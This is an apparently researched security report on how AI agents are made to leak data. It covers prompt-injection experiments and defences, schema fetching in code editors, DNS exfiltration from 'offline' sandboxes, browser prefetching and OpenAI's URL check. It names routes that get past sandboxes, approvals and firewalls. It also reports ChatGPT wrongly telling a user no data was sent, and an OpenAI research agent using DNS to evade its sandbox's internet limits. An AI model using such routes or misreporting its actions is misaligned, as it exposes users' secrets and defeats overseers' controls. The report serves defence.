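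The position of the instructions made only a modest difference to the leak rate. Leaks occurred in 81% of runs when the instructions were in the page's hidden description, 93% when they were in its title, and at rates in between when they were in the body text or link labels. A developer who cleaned up only the description would have prevented very few leaks.

In 95% of the successful attacks, the assistant's final answer looked harmless. The user got a summary of the page, with no sign that the agent had also leaked a secret. Checking only the answers would have missed about 400 of the 423 leaks. Many safety tests for language models check only the answers because they were first developed for chatbots that could only write text.

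Lan and colleagues also ran the assistant 120 times on harmless pages, and it never contacted their collecting server. This is good evidence that the hostile instructions caused the leaks. They describe outbound traffic as a very clean signal of an attack, which it was in the experiment because they already knew which server was hostile. But a company monitoring a working agent sees requests to many unfamiliar sites and has to work out which, if any, is a leak.

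The study examines "implicit prompt injection", its term for hostile instructions that software fetches without the user asking for or seeing them. The experiment fits this description imperfectly because the user had asked for a summary of the page, so the assistant would have needed to read most of the text anyway. The results show what this agent did once hostile text was in its input, but not how often a preview of a link that someone merely mentions would put it there.

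AI News' *Google warns malicious web pages poisoning AI agents* (2026) reports that Google researchers searched a public archive of billions of web pages and found a growing number with hidden instructions for AI systems.

### Which defences worked

The researchers then tested defences on the simplest setup, in which the instructions were in the body of the page and the agent sent everything at once. They ran the agent 30 times under each condition.

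| Defence | How it worked | Runs with an attempt to send data | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, gave only the format for using tools | 30 | 30 |
| Warning in the system prompt | Told the model never to follow instructions from web content | 20 | 20 |
| Tags around web text | Marked the text as untrusted data | 30 | 30 |
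| Warning and tags together | Combined the two measures above | 17 | 17 |
| Domain allowlist | Refused requests to any domain not on a short list | 30 | 0 |
| Suspicious-address check | Refused addresses with features common in attacks | 25 | 0 |
| Keyword filter | Refused addresses containing words associated with secrets | 7 | 0 |
| Randomness filter | Refused addresses containing strings as random as a typical key | 0 | 0 |
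| All of the above | Applied every measure at once | 0 | 0 |

The warning stopped a third of the leaks, and the tags alone stopped none. Using both prevented three more leaks than the warning alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Even with the best of these prompt-level measures, data still leaked in 57% of runs.

The allowlist blocked every request, although the agent followed the hostile instructions and tried to send the secrets in all 30 runs. The test partly guaranteed this result, since the researchers chose a hostile domain that was plainly not on the list. They acknowledge that allowlists are harder to use in practice, because an attacker may find a way through a permitted site. The result does show that the defence didn't depend on the model's judgement, since ordinary code blocked the requests.

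The zero result for the suspicious-address check is weaker evidence that the check works. It looked for certain words in addresses, and the address of the researchers' collecting server contained one of them. An address without those words might have passed.

The results for the two content filters are hard to interpret. Both filters examined a request after the model had written it, so they should not have affected how often the model tried. Yet attempts fell from 30 to 7 with one and to none with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking strings while one filter was active, but they don't explain how it could have known about the filter. For the keyword filter, they suggest that the model sometimes rewrote the secret in another form, but then some secrets should have got past the filter, and the table shows that none did. Perhaps the software counted attempts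 differently in these conditions. Until someone repeats the test, these figures don't justify relying on either filter, or on the result for all the defences combined, which includes both.

### How far the results carry over

The researchers deliberately made conditions easy for the attacker. They placed the secrets directly in the model's input, whereas a real agent might have to open a file or search a mailbox to find them. The system prompt was minimal, and the model was already old and small when the study appeared. The 88% therefore applies to one weak setup and shouldn't be read as the chance that a current commercial agent would leak.

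Lan and colleagues argue that the study may understate the danger, because stronger models use tools more reliably and follow instructions more closely, including hostile ones, and because the instructions it tested were simple and undisguised. This is plausible, but companies also train their newer models to resist such instructions, and the study tested only one model, so it can't show which effect is larger.

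Newer agents can still be hijacked. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in different ways within ten days in July 2026, including Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. These attacks don't provide a rate to compare with the 88%.

The model's age matters much more for the prompt-level rows of the table than for the allowlist row. A current model might well take a warning or a tag more seriously, so the prompt-level figures could be quite different today, but the allowlist would refuse the same request whichever model wrote it. The advantage of network controls over prompt-level ones is therefore the finding most likely to hold for newer models, even though the exact percentages may not.

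For cases that an allowlist can't settle, Lan and colleagues propose tracking where text came from. The software would label everything from a web page as untrusted and apply the same label to any request that text influenced. The system could then block the request, ask the user or log it for review. This could catch a leak even when the outgoing data looks harmless, because the check would depend on the request's origin rather than its wording.

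The researchers did not build this, and it would be difficult to do well. Once a language model has read a web page, that page may influence anything it writes afterward. If the software labels every later request as untrusted, it will constantly interrupt the user, and Lan and colleagues point out that people are bad at judging such requests. To label fewer, the software would need a way to determine which parts of the input influenced each request.

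### Two routes, two controls

In the OpenClaw leak that PromptArmor reported, Telegram made the request, so the defence is to turn off link previews. The eBay assistant in *Silent Egress* contacted the hostile server with its own web tool, which calls for an allowlist on that tool. Neither defence would have stopped both leaks, so an agent that browses the web and talks to people in a messaging app such as Slack or Telegram needs both controls.

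Monitoring the agent's own connections has the same limit. It would have revealed the requests in the eBay experiment, but in the OpenClaw case it would show only ordinary traffic to Telegram. Both research teams instead watched the server that received the requests. A company can do the same before it deploys an agent, by having the agent post a link to a site the company controls, with a harmless marker in the link, and then checking that site's log. If the marker appears before anyone has clicked the link, previews are still on.

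## Schema fetching in code editors

An agent in a code editor can cause a web request by saving a file, without posting a message or opening a web page. The editor may read the saved file and download another file referenced in it.

### What a schema does for a programmer

Many programs keep their settings in JSON, a text format made up of named values. A JSON schema for such a file lists the permitted values and the defaults and describes each entry. For example, if a programmer types "three" instead of 3 for the number of times to retry a failed connection, an editor that has the schema can underline the mistake at once. Without the schema, the programmer might not notice until the program fails.

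In Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, an extension or the user's settings can match a schema to a type of JSON file, or the file itself can contain the schema's web address, according to the editor's guide to editing JSON. Many such addresses point to SchemaStore, a public collection of schemas for common file formats. The programmer gets suggestions and error checking without installing anything. ReSharper, an add-on for programmers, can also download lists of schemas in the background and update them periodically, according to JetBrains' *JSON Schema Catalogs*.

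### A request from an agent with no network tool

A developer who wanted to keep a coding agent offline might give it only tools for reading and writing files. The agent could still read a password and save a JSON file with the password in the schema's address. The editor would then request the schema from that address, which would send the password to whoever ran the server, even if the server had no schema to return.

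The editor makes this request, not the agent, so a record of the agent's tool calls would show only that it read one file and wrote another. A firewall that filters traffic by program would treat the request as normal editor traffic.

Cursor, which is built on VS Code, had this flaw until version 0.51.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49150* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a medium severity score of 5.9 and a publication date of 11 June 2025, the day Aim Labs published EchoLeak. The score may be fairly low because an outsider must first hijack the agent, although EchoLeak also depended on prompt injection and was rated as easy to carry out in both of its official scores.

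### IDEsaster

Ari Marzouk published the IDEsaster research in December 2025 after six months of work. An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with tools for running and testing programs. The research found 30-odd flaws in over ten products, and 24 of the flaws received CVE identifiers, the catalogue numbers for publicly known vulnerabilities. The most surprising finding, Marzouk told The Hacker News, was that several attack chains worked against every AI editor tested.

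The products have different agents, but many are built on the same editor. Resilient Cyber, a podcast that interviewed Marzouk, traces the flaws to this shared layer. A company that builds an AI editor on VS Code inherits years of features that its engineers didn't write.

Schema fetching accounts for only part of the total. The Hacker News lists ten of the identifiers by type of attack. Three concern schemas, and seven concern ways to run an attacker's code.

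| What the agent changed | What the editor then did | Products with an identifier | Products without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A JSON file | Requested a schema from an outside server | Cursor (CVE-2025-49150), Roo Code (CVE-2025-53097), JetBrains Junie (CVE-2025-58335) | GitHub Copilot, Kiro, Claude Code |
| The editor's settings | Ran a program chosen by the attacker | GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code, Zed | Claude Code |
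| The workspace's configuration | Applied settings that led to code execution | GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code | None listed |

Code execution is more serious than a schema leak, which can expose only what the agent has managed to read. An attacker's program can usually do whatever the programmer's account can do, such as altering files or opening its own network connections, so turning off schema downloads would help little against it. Although the research found every product vulnerable, it doesn't show that every editor leaked data through schemas. Zed, for example, appears in the table only for code execution.

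The flaws all start with the agent writing a file. According to The Hacker News, the products approved writes inside the project folder by default, so the code-execution attacks needed no action from the user.

### How the vendors responded

Cursor turned schema downloads off by default about six months before Marzouk published the full findings. This was a strong fix for anyone who kept the default, because it stopped the request no matter what led the agent to write the file.

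The identifiers for Roo Code and Junie are harder to interpret because, in some of the schema cases, the agent read the secret through a search tool that had its own flaw. Repairing that tool would protect files the agent should never have been able to read, but the editor could still send out anything the agent was allowed to read. A company using either product would need to check both that it had installed the update and that the update changed schema downloads.

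Anthropic responded to the reports about Claude Code with a security warning. This is somewhat reasonable, since Claude Code can run alongside editors that Anthropic doesn't make and whose defaults it can't change. But data can still leak this way, and the warning helps only users who understand that editing a file can send data out.

GitHub Copilot and Kiro had no identifier for the schema problem. Their makers may still have fixed it, but security teams often find outdated software by searching for identifiers, which they can't do for this problem in either product.

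Orca Security later found a case of the Copilot problem in GitHub Codespaces, a service that gives programmers a cloud workspace based on VS Code. When a programmer opened a workspace from an issue (a bug report or request, which almost anyone can write on a public project), Copilot immediately received the issue's text as a prompt. Hidden instructions in that text could make Copilot leak the workspace's access token through a schema request, which Codespaces allowed by default. The token let its holder read and change the project's code, so one short request was enough to take over the project.

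GitHub patched the flaw, which Orca named RoguePilot, after Orca reported it, according to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Issues Abused in Copilot Attack Leading to Repository Takeover* (February 2026). Neither Orca nor SecurityWeek specifies what GitHub changed. GitHub could have stopped sending issues to Copilot automatically, protected the token better or restricted schema downloads. Of these, only restricting schema downloads would prevent other kinds of data from leaking the same way. Orca recommends disabling automatic schema fetching or constraining it heavily.

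The workspace ran in GitHub's cloud, so the schema request came from there too, out of reach of an office firewall.

### Trusting some domains and not others

In a Cursor forum thread from June 2026 or earlier, *Lack of JSON support due to CVE-2025-49150*, a user complained that Cursor's fix had removed suggestions and explanations even for the most common configuration files. The user wanted a setting that VS Code had already added, which lets people list the domains they trust for schemas. A related request, *Add setting json.schemaDownload.trustedDomains*, describes a dilemma between working without this help and being exposed to a known attack.

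A Cursor employee confirmed that the editor lacked the trusted-domains setting and could not say when it would be added. The employee suggested turning downloads on only in trusted projects. The user objected that an agent working in one such project might still read files elsewhere on the computer and send them out. The employee agreed and called a list of permitted domains the proper solution.

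The protection such a list gives depends on its defaults. The *coc-json* extension from neoclide, which brings VS Code's JSON support to Vim-family editors, has a setting with the same name. That setting trusts new domains by default and records them automatically, and the user can then block unwanted ones. The editor may already have contacted a hostile domain by the time it appears on the list. The Cursor threads don't include VS Code's own default list of trusted domains, so a company should check it before relying on the setting.

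A sound allowlist would be easier to write for schemas than for general web browsing. Most projects need schemas from only a few places, and a schema host has no need to let strangers see its request logs. The VS Code guide also describes how to avoid the download by keeping a copy of the schema in the project and pointing the editor to it. This should work in Cursor too, since the setting that Cursor turned off controls only downloads from the web. Someone would have to update the copies by hand, but configuration formats rarely change fast enough for this to be much work.

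Editors could instead ignore schema addresses inside files and accept only those in the user's own settings. Programmers would still get help with familiar formats, and an agent that could edit only the project could no longer choose where the editor sends requests.

### What an approval screen leaves out

VS Code now has separate approvals for editing files, fetching web addresses and running commands, as Visual Studio Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains. Similarly, the default preset for OpenAI's Codex agent lets it edit project files freely but makes it ask before using the internet. This preset controls only what Codex does, and the editor downloads schemas. If the editor accepts schemas from any domain, an agent that can edit files can also send data out without asking, even though someone who chose this preset could reasonably think it can't.

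An approval screen lists the agent's tools, but the effect of using a tool also depends on the program around the agent. The same agent with the same permissions could be unable to leak anything in an editor with schema downloads off, and able to leak a password in one with them on. Installing an extension that reacts to new files might change the answer again without adding a line to the screen. (Commands have a similar problem, since one that looks local can still trigger a DNS lookup.)

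A sandbox doesn't necessarily prevent this kind of leak. In VS Code, it mainly restricts terminal commands and doesn't cover the agent's built-in file tools. It also allows outbound connections by default. Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* describes these limits and warns that a sandbox does not guarantee that data stays on the machine.

VS Code's older safeguard, Workspace Trust, doesn't remove the risk either. When a programmer opens an unfamiliar folder, the editor asks whether to trust it. If the programmer says no, the editor switches off risky features in Restricted Mode. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that a member of the VS Code team defended this design in February 2026, after attacks that used automatic tasks in hostile projects. Even with such tasks off by default, the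 team member told critics, "you'd still be vulnerable if you trust the workspace".

That argument is reasonable for someone who is only browsing a stranger's code, but Restricted Mode also disables agents, so anyone who wants to use one has to trust the folder first. The folder may well be trustworthy, yet an agent working in it can still read hostile text from elsewhere. In RoguePilot, that text was in an issue, which a stranger could add to the project.

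### Asking before every edit

One remedy would be to make the agent ask the user before it writes any file. In *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, GitHub describes user confirmation as the primary defence for sensitive tools, such as the one that installs extensions. Confirmation suits actions like installing an extension because they are rare and most people understand what they are agreeing to.

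A coding agent's main job is to edit files, and it may make hundreds of edits in a day. The Stack notes that requiring approval for supposedly safe tools would make the system tedious to use. Microsoft's documentation warns that people pay less attention as they approve more requests. Its developers had met this problem before agents arrived. Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* (2021) acknowledges users' complaints about a large dialog that appeared with every new folder. A programmer who dislikes answering one question per folder is unlikely to read hundreds of questions about edits carefully.

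Even a careful reader could approve a harmful edit, because schema addresses are normal in configuration files. To catch it, the reader would have to know that the editor will contact the address and notice that part of the address is a secret. Review may also come too late. Visual Studio Code's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* points out that edits may already be saved when the user reviews them. Rejecting the change then restores the file but can't undo a request that the editor has already sent.

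Microsoft has taken a middle course by asking users to confirm edits only to sensitive files, a protection introduced in Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025). According to Visual Studio Code's *December 2025 (version 1.108)* (2026), by January 2026 the developers let agents run a project's own scripts without asking, partly because agents could not freely edit the file that defines those scripts. This approach fits the code-execution flaws fairly well, because the dangerous settings are in a few files that seldom change. However, a terminal command can change a file without triggering the edit check, and some approval modes skip the check.

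Requiring approval only for edits to files on a sensitive list works poorly against leaks through schema fetching. Any JSON file can name a schema, so the list would have to include every JSON file, and the programmer would be back to approving routine edits.

It would be better for the editor to ask the user before it contacts a domain for the first time. If an agent edited 200 JSON files whose schemas all came from one collection, the user would then see one prompt instead of 200, with the name of the site about to receive data. Most programmers could answer it without knowing how schemas work. In a company, an administrator could approve a fixed list of domains in advance, and a default-deny rule on developers' machines would enforce the list even if an agent changed the editor's settings.

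## DNS lookups from sandboxes described as offline

A default-deny rule stops a program from connecting to an unapproved server, but it may not stop the DNS lookup that comes before the connection. This matters most in the sandboxes where AI agents run code. OpenAI and Amazon both described such sandboxes as cut off from the internet, but researchers found that DNS lookups could still carry data out of both.

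### How a lookup gets past a block on web traffic

A program in a sandbox usually sends DNS queries to a resolver on the internal network, which passes them on to outside name servers. A firewall around the sandbox detects only a message to an approved internal machine, but the domain's owner receives the name being looked up, including any data the program wrote into it.

Like a DNS resolver, the Teams preview service in EchoLeak was a trusted machine that forwarded requests to servers run by strangers. A resolver is harder to do without, because programs find databases, file storage and update servers by name as their numeric addresses change. When lookups fail, much of this software fails too, often with an unhelpful error message. Administrators therefore tend to leave DNS open even where they block everything else. A lookup also seems harmless because it appears only to fetch an address.

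Sometimes DNS lookups work by default, without anyone having decided to allow them. *DNS Exfiltration From an Air-Gapped VPC* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a test on a private network in Amazon's cloud that had no internet gateway and no public address. Software on the network could still look up `example.com`, because Amazon supplies a resolver with every such network. An auditor would not have found this path in the network's routing table. The lookups stopped only when a DNS firewall, which filters queries by name, refused them.

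Trying to open a web page from inside the sandbox is an equally poor test, because the page fails to load whether or not the lookup got through. A better test is to look up a name in a domain that the company controls and then check whether the query reached that domain's name server.

### ChatGPT's code sandbox

According to Check Point Research, OpenAI described the environment where ChatGPT runs Python as unable to make direct outbound requests. ChatGPT did have an official way to send data to outside services through custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that other people have set up with their own instructions and files. Before a custom GPT sent anything, the user was shown the destination and the data, and could refuse. OpenAI had also restricted web search to prevent it from leaking sensitive chat content. Users could reasonably conclude that their data would leave only with their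 consent.

DNS lookups triggered no such screen. A single hostile prompt could start the leak, and every new message in the conversation might then add to it. Check Point suggests that victims could paste in the prompt themselves, since many websites offer ready-made prompts that promise better results. The instructions could also be built into a custom GPT. OpenAI does not allow people who build custom GPTs to access users' conversations, but the flaw could have given a dishonest builder that access.

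In Check Point's medical demonstration, the user asked whether ChatGPT had sent the uploaded data anywhere, and it confidently answered no. According to the researchers, the model assumed that the sandbox was closed, so it did not recognise the lookups as a transfer that needed the user's approval. The false assumption therefore weakened the model's safeguards as well as misleading the user. A chatbot's account of where data went is not evidence when the chatbot cannot observe network traffic.

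The answers to DNS lookups can also carry information. Check Point used them to control the sandbox from outside. The commands never passed through the model, so the model's safety training could not block them.

OpenAI finished deploying its fix on 20 February 2026, and Check Point published on 30 March, 38 days later. Check Point does not say what OpenAI changed. (Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outside connections, is a separate measure.)

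A fix to a public product may not cover the sandboxes a laboratory uses for its own research. CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS* reports that a research agent in training used DNS to get past its sandbox's internet limits and communicated with an outside chatbot, after which OpenAI paused tool-enabled work on its most capable models.

### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

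AgentCore is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for running AI agents, and its Code Interpreter runs programs that the agents write. Customers could choose a "Sandbox" network mode, which AWS originally advertised as "complete isolation with no external access". The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found that programs in this mode could still look up any public domain name, and published the following timeline.

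| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reported the leak to AWS |
| 4 September 2025 | AWS reproduced it |
| 20 October 2025 | BeyondTrust demonstrated that an outsider could also control the sandbox through DNS |
| 1 November 2025 | AWS deployed a first fix |
| 17 November 2025 | AWS said it had rolled the fix back "due to other factors" and was working on a stronger one |
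| 23 December 2025 | AWS said it would change the documentation instead of fixing the behaviour |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust published its findings |
| 15 April 2026 | AWS closed the route |

AWS argued that the service was working as intended. Sandbox mode allowed connections only to S3, Amazon's file storage service, and programs need DNS to find S3. Customers who wanted full control could choose VPC mode, which connects the interpreter to a private network they configure. AWS also corrected its description of Sandbox mode and thanked BeyondTrust's researcher for prompting the change. AWS's *Resource management* now describes the mode as offering "limited external network access".

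This is partly fair, because S3 access was a key requirement for customers, as BeyondTrust acknowledges, and customers can plan around a clearly documented limit. But a program can find S3 without being able to look up every other name on the internet. Correcting the documentation also does little for customers who chose Sandbox mode because of the earlier promise and had no reason to read the page again.

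The eventual fix supports this criticism. Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, reports that in tests on 26 April 2026, eleven days after the fix, programs in Sandbox mode could look up AWS names and connect to S3 but could not look up outside names. SecureWorld's *Popular AI Sandbox Has a Backdoor* had warned that defenders would struggle to block the DNS route without crippling the sandbox. That now looks too pessimistic for a sandbox that needs only one outside service, though AWS withdrew its first fix, which suggests that the change was not simple to make.

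AWS closed the route 30 days after BeyondTrust published, having left it open for more than six months before that. Publicity probably made a difference. AWS may have been working on a stronger fix all along, but it said otherwise in December. According to Gebala, a second team, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, had reported a DNS leak in the service in November 2025 and published on 7 April.

Gebala believes that AWS had already tightened Sandbox mode by then, and suggests that Unit 42 may have been describing the service's public mode, which has full internet access. Tests on 26 April can't settle either point. BeyondTrust gives a later date for the fix, and AWS had confirmed that Sandbox mode allowed DNS lookups, so Unit 42's description was probably accurate at the time of its report.

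#### Severity and default permissions

AWS decided not to fix the problem, then a week later rated its severity 7.5 out of 10, which counts as high. The initial score in BeyondTrust's report was 8.1. The Hacker News notes that the problem has no CVE identifier, which Gebala attributes to its classification as documented behaviour. A security team that searches for CVE identifiers would therefore miss it, as with the schema leaks in GitHub Copilot and Kiro.

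The interpreter's permissions determined how much an attacker could steal. On AWS, a program acts under a role, which is a set of permissions that the customer assigns. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that the default role in AWS's starter kit for AgentCore could read every S3 storage area in the customer's account and had full access to its DynamoDB databases and to every password and key in Secrets Manager. An interpreter used to calculate averages from a spreadsheet needs almost none of this access.

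Customers could also give the interpreter too much access by accident. BeyondTrust points out that it could take on roles meant for other parts of AgentCore, some of which need to read secrets. In BeyondTrust's demonstration, researchers retrieved made-up customer records, keys and financial figures from S3. If the interpreter's role had let it read only the spreadsheet in question, the same DNS route would have leaked at most that file.

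AWS closed this route with a perimeter control that limited which names the sandbox could look up. Ram Varadarajan, a security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, therefore goes too far when he concludes from the case that perimeter controls are "architecturally insufficient" for AI agents that run code. Still, the case shows why a company shouldn't rely on the perimeter alone. Narrow permissions reduce the harm from any route out, including those nobody has found yet.

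Sandbox mode still allows connections to S3, which holds files for many AWS customers, so Gebala recommends limiting which storage the interpreter's role can use. He did not test whether data could leave through S3.

### A private network with an open resolver

After BeyondTrust published its findings, AWS and outside experts advised customers with sensitive data to move from Sandbox mode to VPC mode. AWS said VPC mode provided "complete network isolation". Gebala tested this claim with a private network that had no route to the internet. Web connections to outside servers failed, but the interpreter could still look up `google.com`.

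Gebala then added AWS's DNS firewall, allowed only Amazon's own names, and reran the test. The outside lookup now failed, while the private AWS service the agent needed still worked. Because only the firewall had changed between runs, this is good evidence that the firewall closed the route. Gebala did not set up an outside name server to confirm that data would reach it, but Check Point and BeyondTrust had already shown that lookups can deliver data this way.

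A customer who followed the advice to move to VPC mode but left out the DNS firewall could have been less protected than before. From 15 April, Sandbox mode blocked outside lookups automatically, but VPC mode did not. AWS had also recommended the firewall, so its full advice was sound, but customers who read the phrase "complete network isolation" had little reason to think they needed another product. Mikhalev's test, published in December 2026, suggests that private networks on AWS still come with an open resolver.

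### Diagnostic commands in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the programmer's own computer and normally asks before it runs a command. To avoid constant questions, Anthropic gave it a list of commands it could run without asking. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* reports that in early 2025 the list included several network diagnostic commands, which programmers use to check whether a server is reachable or to look up a domain name's address.

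These commands all look up a domain name, which a hijacked agent could choose. They presumably seemed safe because they don't alter any files. Claude Code could also read files in the project without asking, so hostile text in a source file could make it leak an access key through a lookup without the programmer approving anything.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.4 by 6 June. Rehberger had proposed removing the diagnostic commands from the list so that the programmer would have to approve them. OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), the official advisory, attributes the flaw (CVE-2025-55284) to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands". Most users received the update automatically, and Anthropic later forced everyone on versions before 1.0.24 to update.

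INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) lists the flaw's severity as 7.1 under the newest version of the scoring system and 7.5 under the older one, both of which count as high.

Asking for approval is a better remedy here than it was for schema fetching, because a coding agent seldom needs to check whether a server is reachable and the programmer would get few extra questions. Anthropic could also have easily caught the mistake before release. Rehberger found the risky commands by giving Claude the list and asking which ones someone could misuse.

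### SalesBleed in Salesforce Agentforce

On 24 September 2026, Zenity Labs published SalesBleed, an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents that work with a company's customer records. An attacker submitted text through a public web form that companies use to collect enquiries from possible customers. The text stayed in the company's records until an employee asked Agentforce to process the enquiry. The agent then treated the text as instructions and could read other records, including company names and deal sizes.

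*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes the leak as DNS-based. Two more detailed accounts, *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) and *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026), instead describe data leaving through an image that the employee's browser loaded and through a link preview that Slack fetched.

The descriptions are compatible, because fetching an image or a page normally begins with a DNS lookup, but they imply different defences. Restricting DNS in the agent's sandbox would not have stopped requests from an employee's browser or from Slack's servers. According to the fuller accounts, SalesBleed resembles the image and preview leaks more than the flaws in ChatGPT and AgentCore.

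Salesforce had a filter, Trusted URLs, that was supposed to block links and images from unapproved domains, but it misread some addresses and let them through. Antipov adds that Agentforce could show the employee a message that it had blocked the content even though the request had already gone out. An employee who saw that message would have had no reason to report a leak.

Zenity told Salesforce about the problems on 1 June. Poireault dates the filter's repair to 18 August, and the other two accounts say it was confirmed on 19 August. A related flaw let a hijacked agent post messages in a company's Slack channels without asking the employee or clearly showing who had sent them. By 21 September, Salesforce had made its last change, which requires the employee's approval before such a post. SalesBleed has no CVE identifier, and 三村 found no public report of real attacks.

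### Lookups that browsers make in advance

Browsers can also look up a link's domain before anyone clicks it, so that the page loads faster if someone does. This is called DNS prefetching. If an agent wrote the link, the domain's owner could learn what the agent put in the domain name even if the user never clicks.

A web page can request prefetching with a tag that names a domain the visitor will probably need. Firefox has supported this tag on encrypted pages since version 127 (2024). Some browsers also prefetch the domains of ordinary links, even without a tag. Chrome and the browsers that share its code have traditionally done this on unencrypted pages, but on encrypted pages only if the site turns it on. Since almost every AI chat service uses encrypted pages, an ordinary link in a chatbot's answer should not normally trigger a lookup. The risk would be higher in an HTML preview that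 let an agent write its own tags.

A content security policy (CSP) doesn't prevent DNS lookups made in advance, because they load no content. A site that forbids all outside content could still have pages that cause outside lookups.

Sites can send browsers the header `X-DNS-Prefetch-Control: off`. It is not part of an official web standard and is mainly meant to control automatic lookups for links, so it may not stop lookups from explicit prefetch tags in every browser. A developer who displays text or pages written by an agent should therefore also remove prefetch tags before the browser receives them.

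An administrator can turn off prefetching on all of a company's computers with the `NetworkPredictionOptions` policy in Chrome and Microsoft Edge, or the `NetworkPrediction` policy in Firefox. In Chrome and Edge, the policy also stops other preparations, such as connecting to a server early. Pages may load slightly more slowly but should otherwise work as before. Browser makers have changed these defaults over the years, so an administrator should repeat the lookup test after major updates.

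None of the leaks in AI products described above clearly depended on prefetching. But the remedy takes little effort, especially on computers where agents operate a browser.

### Restricting the resolver

A defender can take DNS away from a sandbox altogether, limit it to approved names, or leave it open and record the queries.

| Remedy | Effect on leaks through DNS | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
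| No resolver | Stops them, if the sandbox also has no other path to a name server | Software that finds anything by name, including cloud storage and package downloads |
| A resolver that answers only approved names | Stops them unless an outsider can read queries for an approved name | Any service missing from the list |
| Query logging | Stops none, but helps a company discover and investigate them | Nothing, though the logs need storage, review and protection |

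Removing the resolver suits an agent that only analyses files the user has uploaded. Developers can install the usual software packages in advance, and the surrounding system can copy files in and out, so the agent's code never has to look up another machine's address. If the agent needs a few internal services, an administrator can write their addresses into the sandbox by hand. This works badly for cloud services, whose addresses change often.

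Coding agents usually need more. AWS's *Network architecture* describes a sample system for such agents, with a resolver that allows lookups for GitHub, two large public collections of software packages, and AWS's own services. Developers can add names for particular projects. The two collections hold JavaScript and Python packages, so an agent working in Go or Rust might be unable to download packages until someone extended the list.

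AWS suggests running the system in observation mode for one or two weeks, during which it records unapproved lookups but lets them through. The administrator then adds any missing names and switches to blocking. This should prevent most of the breakage. However, observation mode is the default, so a company that never changes the setting will record leaks without blocking them.

The sample system also lets lookups through if the DNS firewall fails. AWS chose this so that a brief fault wouldn't ruin agent sessions that can last up to eight hours. That is sensible for ordinary programming work. For an agent that can read valuable secrets, it would be better to block lookups during a fault and accept the lost work, because the company can rerun the session but can't take back a leaked secret.

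All the agents in the system share one list of approved names, so a name added for one project becomes available to every other project. A company that wants a shorter list for an especially sensitive project would have to put that project on a separate network.

An allowlist of domain names protects better against leaks through DNS than against leaks through web traffic. Anyone can publish a website on GitHub's servers, so AWS warns that data could leak through the GitHub domains it approves. But a DNS lookup for a name under one of those domains normally goes to name servers that GitHub controls, so the website's owner can't read the query. Administrators should be more careful with domains whose owners let customers run name servers for their own part of the domain, because those customers can read the queries sent there.

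DNS rules only control lookups, so the network also needs a rule that blocks direct connections to unapproved IP addresses. AWS's sample has no such rule, which AWS considers acceptable for a "confused agent" but not for a "sophisticated adversary". AWS estimates that the DNS firewall costs less than a dollar a month, and that a firewall that would also block these connections costs about $274 a month for each connection point. Even the higher price is small for a company with valuable secrets.

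Restricting the resolver is also less practical on a programmer's laptop than in a sandbox, because programmers visit too many sites for a short list of allowed domains to cover. Some browsers can send DNS lookups to an outside resolver over an encrypted connection, so an administrator who relies on the company's resolver has to turn that option off.

With either kind of resolver, query logs would help a company work out what had leaked. In AWS's sample, the logs record each name looked up, the machine that made the lookup and whether the firewall allowed it, and AWS keeps them for 30 days. But a password could leave in a single lookup long before anyone read the log. The log would then contain the password too, so the company should limit who can read it.

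## OpenAI's URL check and Lockdown Mode

A firewall or DNS filter can block unapproved sites, but most filters allow every address on an approved site, including one that an agent has just written to contain a secret. In January 2026, OpenAI published a rule for ChatGPT that applies to the whole address. OpenAI has explained its defences against these leaks in more detail than most vendors, so outsiders can judge the design as well as the flaws that researchers have found.

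### Which addresses an agent may load

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a rule that lets an agent load a web address automatically only if an independent crawler has already seen that exact address on the public web. A crawler is a program that discovers pages by following links, as search engines do. OpenAI's crawler has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.

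Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to plan a trip to a museum. The crawler has already found `museum.example/opening-hours` through a link on the museum's home page, so ChatGPT can load it automatically. If ChatGPT instead adds the user's name to the address, as in `museum.example/opening-hours?visitor=maria-lopez`, the crawler has never seen that version, so ChatGPT won't load it automatically, even if the museum is honest.

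The rule works because nobody could have written a secret into an address that was already public before the agent read the secret. OpenAI claims only that such an address is "much less likely" to contain private data. That caution seems right, since people sometimes publish private links by mistake and a crawler could record one. The crawler also has to stay separate from users' conversations. If it collected addresses from them, an address that an agent had built from one person's data could enter the index and count as public.

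When an address isn't in the index, ChatGPT either tries a different site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. The user can still open or copy the link. The same check applies to images, so it covers automatic requests as well as pages that an agent deliberately opens.

OpenAI also published a technical paper on the design, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. Rehberger discusses it in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, and understands that ChatGPT treats an address as safe for the rest of a chat if the user entered it in a message. This exception is sensible when the user types the address, but a user who pastes in a long document may not have looked at every link in it.

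### Why a list of trusted sites wasn't enough
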